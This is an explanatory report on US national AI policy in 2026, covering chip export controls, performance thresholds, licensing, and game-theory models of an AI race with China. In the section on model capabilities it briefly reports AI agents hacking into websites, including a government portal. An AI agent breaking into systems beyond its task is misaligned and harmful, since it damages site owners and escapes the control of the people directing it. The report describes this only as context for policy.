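# How competition with China and trade interests shape national AI policy, and whether warnings of catastrophe change it

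## What national AI policy consists of and who makes it in Washington

On 16 November 2026 the United States tightened its limits on Chinese companies' use of American AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces such limits, filed a rule against renting the chips to those companies from data centres in other countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same day, President Donald Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, where Xi called for more communication on trade and coordination against AI's safety risks, as Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports.

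National AI policy is everything a government does to steer how people develop, sell and use artificial intelligence. In the United States, no single law or department covers all of it. Its main parts are controls on chips, promotion of exports, rules for the companies that build AI, government testing, military use and diplomacy.

### The parts of the policy

An export control is a legal limit on sending a product or technology to particular countries or companies, or for particular uses. BIS enforces these controls mostly through licences, which exporters apply for and the agency approves, refuses or grants with conditions. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. Approved goods do not always ship. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites licensing records showing that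 Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. None had shipped as of that month.

The government also promotes sales of American AI abroad, alongside the limits. In July 2025 Trump ordered a programme to help American companies sell whole AI packages abroad, from chips to applications. BIS (2026) repeated this aim when it announced the November rule, saying the United States was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes". But on 20 November Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the country, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). It is hard to see how a programme to spread American AI abroad would work under such a ban.

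Developers face lighter rules, which mainly apply to the makers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The clearest binding duties come from states. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and New York and Illinois have copied it, as WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) notes. In early December 2026, federal bills on frontier model safety and incident reporting had not become law. Much of what developers do for the federal government is therefore voluntary, with no legal penalty for declining.

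A centre inside the Commerce Department handles AI testing. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and later the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The White House prefers "super intelligence", or SI, as a term for AI in general, and said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Elsewhere the term usually means a machine far beyond human ability, so it can be misread in American documents of late 2026. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask what testing CAISI still does, and whether changes of leadership and staff have weakened its independence.

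The armed forces buy AI and are also a reason to keep it from rivals. A Pentagon memo of 3 December 2026 sets milestones for a new four-star Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, though support in Congress looks doubtful, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after Shenzhen that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision by an AI system, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese readout has only a general sentence about human control and does not mention military decisions.

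In diplomacy, Trump prefers deals between two governments to international rules. In September 2026 he and Xi agreed to set up a channel for urgent communication about AI incidents. But shortly before his November meeting with Xi, he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

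### Why chips give Washington leverage

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. To train it, a developer adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the model's outputs improve. Most of the work is simple arithmetic that many processors can do at the same time, so developers link thousands of specialised chips in data centres. Running the finished model for customers takes more of the same hardware. Engineers call this processing power "compute". Governments can block chips more easily than training methods, because chips have to be shipped from a factory through customs, while a method can be sent abroad by email.

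Very few companies can make the best AI chips. Nvidia, in California, designs most of them, and AMD is its main American competitor. Neither owns a chip factory, so TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures their advanced designs. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. Tokyo Electron, in Japan, makes other equipment that chip factories need.

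The US government can order Nvidia and AMD to stop selling because they are American companies. It also claims authority over some goods made in foreign factories with American technology or software. To control other foreign goods, it needs allies to cooperate or has to pressure them. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that under the Match Act, a bill before Congress in December 2026, American officials would first negotiate with key allies over chipmaking equipment, and the administration would then apply US controls beyond US territory.

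Using this leverage costs the companies money. ASML has told investors to expect about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue from China, and Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October, Eastland reports. The leverage may also not last. On 20 November, Trump said he was worried that China would make its own chips if Americans refused to sell.

Another weakness of the export controls is that computing power, unlike a chip, does not have to pass through customs. A Chinese company can rent it over the internet from a data centre in, say, Malaysia, which lawyers call remote access. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips after BIS tightened controls on China in the early 2020s. Some of those chips probably served Chinese customers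 remotely. Others may have been diverted to China. Diversion means moving a legally exported chip to a buyer or country that is not allowed to have it.

### Who decides

The president can act fastest because he can issue an executive order without a vote in Congress. He uses these orders to direct how federal agencies use powers that Congress has already given them. The next president can cancel an order with a signature, as Trump did with President Joe Biden's main AI order on Trump's first day back in office. Presidents also decide individual trade questions. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, Lau and colleagues report. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

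BIS turns such decisions into rules and licences. Its power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the November rule may exceed that authority. BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing power was not an export, since nothing was shipped to the user. It had also backed the Remote Access Security Act bill, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress. In November it issued the rule under the 2018 Act anyway. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a claim to wider powers, and a company challenging the rule in court would probably dispute that claim first. BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which binds companies before they are invited to comment, in this case for 60 days.

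Commerce is formally responsible for chip rules, but other departments can write them. BIS said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's staff for foreign and security policy, had written the November rule and directed its release. Agencies do not normally say that someone else wrote their rules, and WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign of a split inside the government. The State Department also helped draft the November rule, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours selling American chips to China, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent takes a harder line.

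Congress works slowly, but its statutes outlast a president. Because few bills pass alone, members try to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. House and Senate negotiators agree on one text, and the leaders of both chambers and the chairs of the committees concerned can each refuse an addition. In 2025 lobbying led by Nvidia and backed by the White House got the Gain AI Act, a chip measure, removed at this stage. Eastland reports that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include three other chip measures, though they were not yet law.

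Congress can also hold hearings and issue subpoenas. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, by margins of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and will control these powers from January. No single committee has jurisdiction over AI. Some incoming chairs were already lobbying against a special House panel on AI because they wanted to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite.

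States have no say over exports or treaties, but they regulate business, which makes them the main source of binding AI rules inside the country. Congress could override their rules through preemption, a federal law that displaces state laws. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general asked Congress not to do so. The law firm WilmerHale thinks broad preemption is unlikely under the new majorities because Democrats have generally proposed "floor" preemption, which leaves stricter state laws in force.

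### Three aims

Officials use these instruments for different aims. One is security against a rival, which means keeping China's armed forces and AI developers behind those of the United States. Another is commercial gain, which means sales and investment. A third is safety from AI itself, which means lowering the chance that an AI system does large-scale harm, whoever built it.

A single measure can serve all of these aims. BIS justified the November rule on the grounds of national security and the worldwide adoption of American technology. Its press release does not mention harm from AI systems themselves, but a supporter could add that governments have fewer companies to watch if fewer can train frontier models. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 also combined aims. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that it created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced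 chips and controlled model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Controlling weights serves a security aim by keeping them from China, and it also keeps them from terrorists.

Negotiators also mix the aims. The Trump–Xi meetings of May and September 2026 produced a $30 billion framework for cutting tariffs, a promise of better communication about AI risks and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

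If a government tightens chip controls soon after scientists warn of a catastrophe, its motive is hard to infer, because rivalry alone may explain the decision. Rules that bind a country's own developers are better evidence of concern about safety, because a government that cared only about winning would have less reason to impose them.

### Main US measures, October 2022 to December 2026

| Date | Measure | Source |
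| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 October 2022 | BIS restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China | The rule itself |
| October 2023 | BIS extends the chip limits to third countries where the chips are for companies with headquarters in China or Macau | The National Law Review |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs an order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Executive Order 14110 |
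| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule | Holland & Knight |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | Executive Order 14148 |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule and not enforce it | The National Law Review |
| 23 July 2025 | Trump orders a programme to promote AI exports | Executive Order 14320 |
| December 2025 | The administration agrees to H200 sales to approved Chinese customers | Lau and colleagues |
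| September 2026 | Trump and Xi agree to create a channel for AI incidents | Daily Sabah |
| 16 November 2026 | BIS files the remote access rule, in force from 19 November, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster; Holland & Knight |
| 20 November 2026 | Trump announces that he and Xi will set "joint guardrails" on AI, without details | WGCU |
| 23 November 2026 | Commerce adds the data-centre company Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List | Lau and colleagues |
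| 3 December 2026 | Scott clears three chip bills for the annual defence bill; not yet law | Eastland |

### What the models can already do

Governments care about AI policy partly because of what frontier models did in 2026. Daily Sabah reports that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks online by themselves) from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal, and that other laboratories then reported similar incidents. People also use these skills deliberately. WilmerHale describes a surge in AI-enabled cyberattacks, which the federal cybersecurity agency has to counter after cuts to its staff and budget. These reports show that such break-ins happen, but they give no success rate, so they don't show how reliably a model can carry one out.

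## The argument that rivalry makes governments cut safety

Break-ins by AI agents give a government a reason to slow its AI developers down. The usual reply is the race argument, the claim that a country must not slow or burden its developers because a rival would gain the lead.

### The case for racing and the case against

The strongest version of the argument is about military power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes him alongside Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". The same year, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme to reach human-level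 AI first, like the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. If they are right about the stakes, a country that comes second is at the mercy of the winner, and a year spent on safety tests could decide who wins.

A more modest version needs no decisive weapon. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, report. This version only requires that China carry on while the United States stops. (Whether China is in fact racing is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

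Critics answer that racing causes much of the danger. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model in which a developer is safe as long as its most capable system stays below the level it knows how to handle. Safety researchers can use current AI systems to prepare for later ones. If developers replace each generation twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with it, so they know less by the time systems reach any given level of capability. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder.

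Racing to develop AI may be dangerous for everyone and still be the best choice for each country, given what the others do. Political scientists call a similar problem the security dilemma: one state arms to protect itself, its neighbour feels less safe and arms too, and both end up worse off. Whether AI rivals face such a dilemma depends on what each stands to gain and lose, which several researchers have tried to work out with mathematical models.

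### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest and simplest of these models. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

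A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team's AI works, it gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster when e = 1.

Now take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. The paper gives the result in a few lines, and the steps behind it are short. Suppose the leader picks safety s. The follower has two options:

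- It can accept defeat. The leader's AI works with probability s, so the follower expects s(1 − e).
- It can cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is enough to win. It then expects about s − Δ.

Cutting safety pays if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the follower to undercut it. It therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is 1 or more. This gives the following chances of disaster:

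| Leader's advantage | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Δ = 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| Δ = 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| Δ = 0.4 | 60% | 20% | 0% |

Nobody can measure a country's capability or enmity on these scales, so the figures are useful for their pattern, not as forecasts. A longer lead makes the race safer (down each column), which is an argument for chip controls, if they work. Less enmity also makes it safer (along each row), which is an argument for agreements and joint projects. Armstrong and his co-authors recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams.

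The risk depends only on the ratio of the lead to the enmity, so doubling the lead reduces the risk as much as halving the enmity. But a policy can change both. If a government doubles its lead by holding back its rival's industry, and each side comes to dread the other's victory twice as much, the risk stays the same.

The model also has a parameter, µ, for how far teams can differ in capability. When µ is large, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on precautions. This suggests that the race argument's force against a safety measure depends on how much time the measure would take, a question its users often skip. The argument has much less force against a duty to report serious incidents, which takes very little of a developer's time, than against a two-year pause, which could lose a narrow lead.

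### Whether a lead protects

Many supporters of the race argument think that an American lead is the best protection. They say a country can stop to make its systems safe only if it is well ahead of its rivals. The table supports this view, but only because the leader in the model has already won and can use its advantage only for safety, whereas a real government might use it to get further ahead.

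The follower is also harmless in that model, because it never wins in equilibrium and so only the leader's caution matters. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe dropped this assumption in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), where either state can deploy a risky technology before learning how to control it. The state behind waits if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable. If the rivals are very hostile and it is close behind, it risks deploying early, and in that case the shared risk falls when it catches up. A lead therefore improves safety if it is very long or if relations are tolerable, but a short lead over a bitter rival can be more dangerous than a tie. Advocates of a US lead would have to show that the lead is, or could become, very long.

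The same paper finds that when states are holding back from the riskiest version of a technology, making it somewhat safer can persuade them to use it. This effect, called risk compensation, cancels some of the benefit and may even raise the total risk. Better safety methods are still worth looking for, but the finding is a reason to ask what governments will do with them.

A leading state could also trade knowledge for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the lagging state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement because both sides do better by keeping it. But when the reward for being first is high, it works only if the gap between the rivals falls in a middle range. Sharing discoveries in this way would conflict with a policy of denying technology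 to China.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

People who make the race argument often describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. An agreement is then nearly worthless because each side will break it. Katzke and Futerman think the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and argue that racing is foolish for that very reason.

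Their case rests on three dangers. China or Russia might attack an American project before it was finished, because they would see it as a threat to their survival. An AI able to defeat the armies of great powers would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and developing it fast enough to gain that advantage would leave little time to learn how to control it. If the makers kept control, the few people in charge could use the AI to overpower their own country's democracy as easily as a foreign state.

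If winning is this dangerous, each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and give illustrative payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice whenever a state thinks its rival is more than one-in-nine likely to do the same, so even quite poor verification can be enough to persuade it to hold back.

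But this conclusion depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, a state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival wouldn't race before it held back itself. If it were 11, the state would race however confident it was, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma after all. So the main disagreement is about how good it would be to win alone, and Aschenbrenner's view of that is far from Katzke and Futerman's. I don't see how the mathematics could settle it.

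This critique also applies to only some American policy. Katzke and Futerman wrote in 2024 that the dominant aim in US politics was a general technological advantage over China, and that pursuing it need not involve a race to superintelligence. An official who expects AI to strengthen the economy and the army gradually can reject their starting assumption and therefore most of their argument.

Roussel and colleagues turn the question into thresholds. In their model two states each choose to race or to pause, and racing carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. They measure the cost of a catastrophe against the value of a safe victory. Take two equally capable states, a winner that takes everything and little doubt about the technology. Their formulas then give three outcomes:

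- If the catastrophe costs less than about 1.6 times what a safe victory is worth, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they may race or pause, depending on whether they trust each other.
- Above about 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other does not.

In this model, a joint pause is harder to reach when one state has a lead. If the leader would win 80 per cent of the time with both sides pausing, the state behind agrees to pause only when the cost passes about 3.1, compared with 1.6 without a lead, because it has less to lose by taking the risk.

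The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the moratorium that the paper defends. The algebra is sound, but the evidence that governments increasingly fear a catastrophe is weaker because it relies on Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump has revoked.

Trust also depends on what leaders say about each other. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that talk of a race to superintelligence goes beyond the evidence about China's intentions and may create the race it describes. His argument is strong in a trust dilemma, where a false belief that the rival is racing is enough to start a race. The talk would matter much less in a prisoner's dilemma, since both sides would race anyway. But a government that wrongly believed its rival was holding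 back could also lose badly.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues reached a surprising conclusion about information, which is that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With two teams, enmity at 1 and µ at 2, their formulas put the chance of disaster at zero in that case. It rises to 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42 per cent if everyone knows everything. A team that finds a rival close behind cuts its precautions, and a team in the dark does not know that it needs to. (More teams also make things worse in most cases. With five teams in the dark, the chance of disaster is 60 per cent instead of zero.)

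Later work has qualified this conclusion. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that rivals who learn they are far apart compete less, while those who learn they are close drop their precautions. In their model, public information is usually safer than private information. The exception is a race in which a small lead almost guarantees victory, which is the kind Aschenbrenner describes.

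The case for openness is stronger if rivals can react to each other over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If AI gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, they race. When it is high enough, constant full-speed racing is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can last, and each firm would prefer joint restraint but can't bring it about by slowing down on its own. In one of their examples, a leader earns 0.3448 per unit of initial profit if it races alongside its rival, but 0.3396 if it slows while the rival keeps racing, because slowing gives up its lead for only a short period of safety.

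In that middle range, firms hold back because they fear that cheating will set off a race, so restraint depends on how quickly a rival would notice the cheating. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and releasing it. If the delay is too long, a firm can build up a large lead in secret, and joint restraint breaks down. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China, which is plausible, although a government's aims are harder to specify than a firm's profits.

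The two findings on secrecy are compatible. Armstrong's teams make a single choice and never meet again, so they can use information about their rivals only to decide how much risk to take, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival that cheats. A long rivalry between two governments looks more like the second case, at least until one of them thinks it is about to win permanently. Katzke and Futerman believe states could check on each other, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. They admit this would change if developers could spread training over many smaller sites.

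### Threatening the other side's data centres

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed another way to hold rivals back in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). A state that bid for AI dominance would face sabotage by its rivals, from cyberattacks to strikes on its data centres. They named this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argued that the threat already exists. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the idea as one that could sustain cooperation between the United States and China.

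The proposal is attractive because it requires no trust. Each side holds back because it expects an attack if it doesn't. Katzke and Futerman agree that a state might well attack, and that it might hope to keep a limited strike from turning into a full war. But they see this danger as a reason to agree on limits before anyone starts, and they suggest that once leaders understood the danger, fear of conflict might be enough to enforce those limits.

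I find the timing least convincing. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, which is hard to miss. But this threat requires a government to strike before its rival's bid for dominance succeeds, so it would need to know how close the rival was. Striking too early could start a war between nuclear powers over an ordinary data centre, and waiting too long would make the threat useless. The release delay in Fudenberg and Koh's model is a milder form of the same problem. Much AI progress also comes from better software, which satellites can't photograph. The idea would be more convincing if governments had agreed on what counts as a bid for dominance.

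### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat a country as one player that sets its own level of safety. In the United States, private firms build the AI, and they race each other as well as China. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories racing from AI that can automate programming to AI that outperforms human experts in every field. In the model, the race takes 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on how much computing power each laboratory uses for research would stretch the race to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 4.1 per cent. If one laboratory slows alone, its rivals slow only part of the way and the benefit is much smaller.

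Gan took the figures of 18 months and 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents his results as illustrations. The comparison between policies is more useful than the numbers. Forcing every laboratory to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety only lowers the risk to 53.6 per cent, because the laboratories keep racing. A US law could impose a common limit on American firms, which would answer their complaint that they cannot slow down alone. But it would not bind Chinese firms, so the argument about racing China would remain.

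None of these models includes trade, so the leader cannot sell the follower the equipment it needs to catch up. The United States, however, has approved chip sales to China. In Armstrong's terms, such a sale shortens the lead but might also reduce enmity, so the risk could rise or fall.

The model of two rational states also leaves out elections, as Roussel and colleagues acknowledge. A president serves four years and wants his party to keep power, so he may value investment now over a lower risk of disaster under a successor. Voters who fear AI could instead push him to reduce that risk.

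The models also include little about how a government comes to believe that its rival is racing, though nearly everything in the trust dilemma depends on that belief. Officials base it on intelligence reports, announcements by Chinese leaders and companies, and information from American firms that know a good deal about their Chinese competitors. Some of those firms would also bear the cost of new safety rules, so they have a reason to make the race sound closer than it is.

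## How US export controls on AI chips work

A government that wants a longer lead can speed up its own developers or slow down its rival's. The United States tries to slow Chinese developers mainly by limiting the chips they can use. The rules run to hundreds of pages, but a single sale involves most of them. Suppose a company in California wants to send 1,000 Nvidia H200 chips to an internet company in Shanghai.

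### Measuring the chip

The seller starts with the Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled product a code. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090, and computers that contain them have 4A090. Whether a chip belongs there depends mostly on its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Chips can work with numbers of several lengths, and the rule uses whichever length gives the highest TPP. Multiplying a chip's speed by the length in bits makes the results comparable. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers can usually do about 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both figures give a TPP of 16,000.

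The rule counts a chip's speed without "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some numbers that are zero. Nvidia's advertised figure for the H200, 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, assumes sparsity. Without it, the H200 does 1,979 trillion operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

A second measure, performance density, is the TPP divided by the area of the processor's silicon in square millimetres. The H200 has 814 square millimetres, which gives 19.4. Since October 2023 the limits for data-centre chips have been:

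- **Upper band (3A090.a):** a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
- **Lower band (3A090.b):** a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Exporters need a licence for either band, but for the lower one they can often use an exception after notifying BIS. Nvidia's specifications put its three best-known chips of the period here:

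| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Performance density | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Below both bands |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Upper band |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Upper band |

The H20's TPP is 32 points below the lower band, and its density is also just under the limit. Nvidia designed it this way for Chinese customers after BIS had published the limits. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, which TPP does not measure.

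### Getting a licence

Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on where the chips are going, who is buying them and what the buyer will do with them. Before November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send upper-band chips to about 40 countries. They also needed one to send these chips anywhere if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains. The headquarters test stops a Shanghai company from avoiding the licence requirement by buying through a European subsidiary. The embargoed group, labelled D:5 in the rules, has 22 members, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

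The California seller therefore has to apply to BIS. Its application states the order's total TPP, which is the sum of the TPP of each chip, according to the regulations that CustomsMobile reproduces. For 1,000 H200s, the total is 15,832,000. BIS shares the application with the Defense, State and Energy departments and decides under a review policy published in advance. A "presumption of denial" means the application will almost certainly fail. Under "case-by-case" review the outcome is open, and under a "presumption of approval" the application will probably succeed.

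Until January 2026, an H200 for Shanghai faced a presumption of denial. BIS then moved it to case-by-case review, on conditions that it set out in the Federal Register (2026):

- The chip was already on sale in the United States on 15 January 2026, and an independent American laboratory has confirmed the performance of a sample from the shipment.
- Total shipments of that product to China and Macau stay at or below half of what the company has shipped to American customers.
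- The sale does not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
- The sale is not for a military or otherwise prohibited use.
- The buyer screens its own customers to keep unauthorised users from renting the chips, and the exporter lists any remote users based in China, Russia and six other places.

The laboratory test can only show that a crate contains H200s, so BIS has to rely largely on what the buyer tells the exporter about who will use them. The policy also covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States on their way to China. It keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites outside China, so the Shanghai company would have a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in China than for one in Malaysia.

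### The Entity List and the foreign direct product rule

The seller also has to check the buyer's name against the Entity List. A committee of officials from the Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides who is on it. The committee adds a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, according to BIS, so any one department can keep a company on the list.

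Until September 2025, a listed company could get around the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary with a different name. BIS then extended them to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed firms. It suspended this "Affiliates Rule" within weeks, after trade negotiations with China. The suspension was due to run until 10 November 2026 (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*).

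The foreign direct product rule is meant to stop the Shanghai company from getting around these controls by ordering the same chips from a dealer in Taiwan. It puts a chip made abroad under US law if the chip, or essential equipment in the factory that made it, is the direct product of certain American software or technology. All advanced chip factories depend on American tools or design software, so in practice the rule covers nearly every advanced AI chip in the world. A chip also stays under US control when a foreign company builds it into a server, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes.

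BIS can also combine the list with the direct product rule. In December 2024 it created a "footnote 5" label for some listed companies. Foreign-made goods bound for a company with that label can fall under US law even when the same goods could go freely to a company without it. The law firm Blank Rome (2024) describes this as one of two new direct product rules issued that month.

### How BIS kept changing the limits

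Before October 2022, US rules mostly blocked sales to military users and particular companies, so an ordinary Chinese technology firm could buy Nvidia's best chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) feared that these chips would still help China's armed forces, and its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) gives Chinese military modernisation as the reason for the controls. The October 2022 rule covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them, supercomputers and some chipmaking equipment (BIS, Federal Register, 2023).

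But that rule covered a chip only if it both reached what would now be a TPP of 4,800 and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia made the H800 by slowing the links of its H100 to 400 gigabytes per second while keeping the processing power, and could sell it to China without a licence. Slow links make it harder to train a large model, because the work is spread across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Good engineers can reduce this problem by arranging the work so that the chips exchange less.

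Access Partnership's *Access Alert* describes how BIS dropped the test for link speed in October 2023. That change put the H800 far over the limit. BIS added a test for performance density at the same time. Without it, a company could have designed small chips, each with a TPP under 4,800, and put enough of them in one server to match an H100.

Chinese companies could still try to make their own AI chips, but these need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. South Korean companies make most of this memory. In December 2024, BIS added it to the export controls and tightened the rules on chipmaking tools. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the aims as delaying China's progress in advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry. These aims are much broader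 than keeping particular chips from the Chinese military.

A Chinese designer could also have its chips made at a foreign factory while lying about their purpose. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) addressed this. Factories must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless BIS trusts the designer or someone reliable attests that the chip falls outside the limits.

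The AI Diffusion Rule of the same month was about chips reaching China through other countries. Its worldwide licence requirement sorted countries into three tiers, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* sets out:

- Eighteen close partners could receive chips largely freely.
- Most other countries had a national allowance, which the rule set at 790 million TPP until the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Approved data-centre operators could get chips outside it.
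- China and other embargoed countries stayed under a presumption of denial.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* controlled the weights of only the most capable closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights. It was the first US chip rule to treat a trained model as something like a weapon design. BIS abandoned the rule shortly before 15 May 2025, when companies would have had to start complying.

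Meanwhile the H20 had exposed a weakness in TPP itself. To produce each piece of text, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, so its speed at serving users often depends more on memory than on arithmetic. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,350 for the H100. A chip that was legal to sell to China was thus in one important respect faster than a banned one. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia privately that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or link speed. BIS can do this by letter without writing a new rule. (It began granting licences again that summer, in return for a share of the revenue.)

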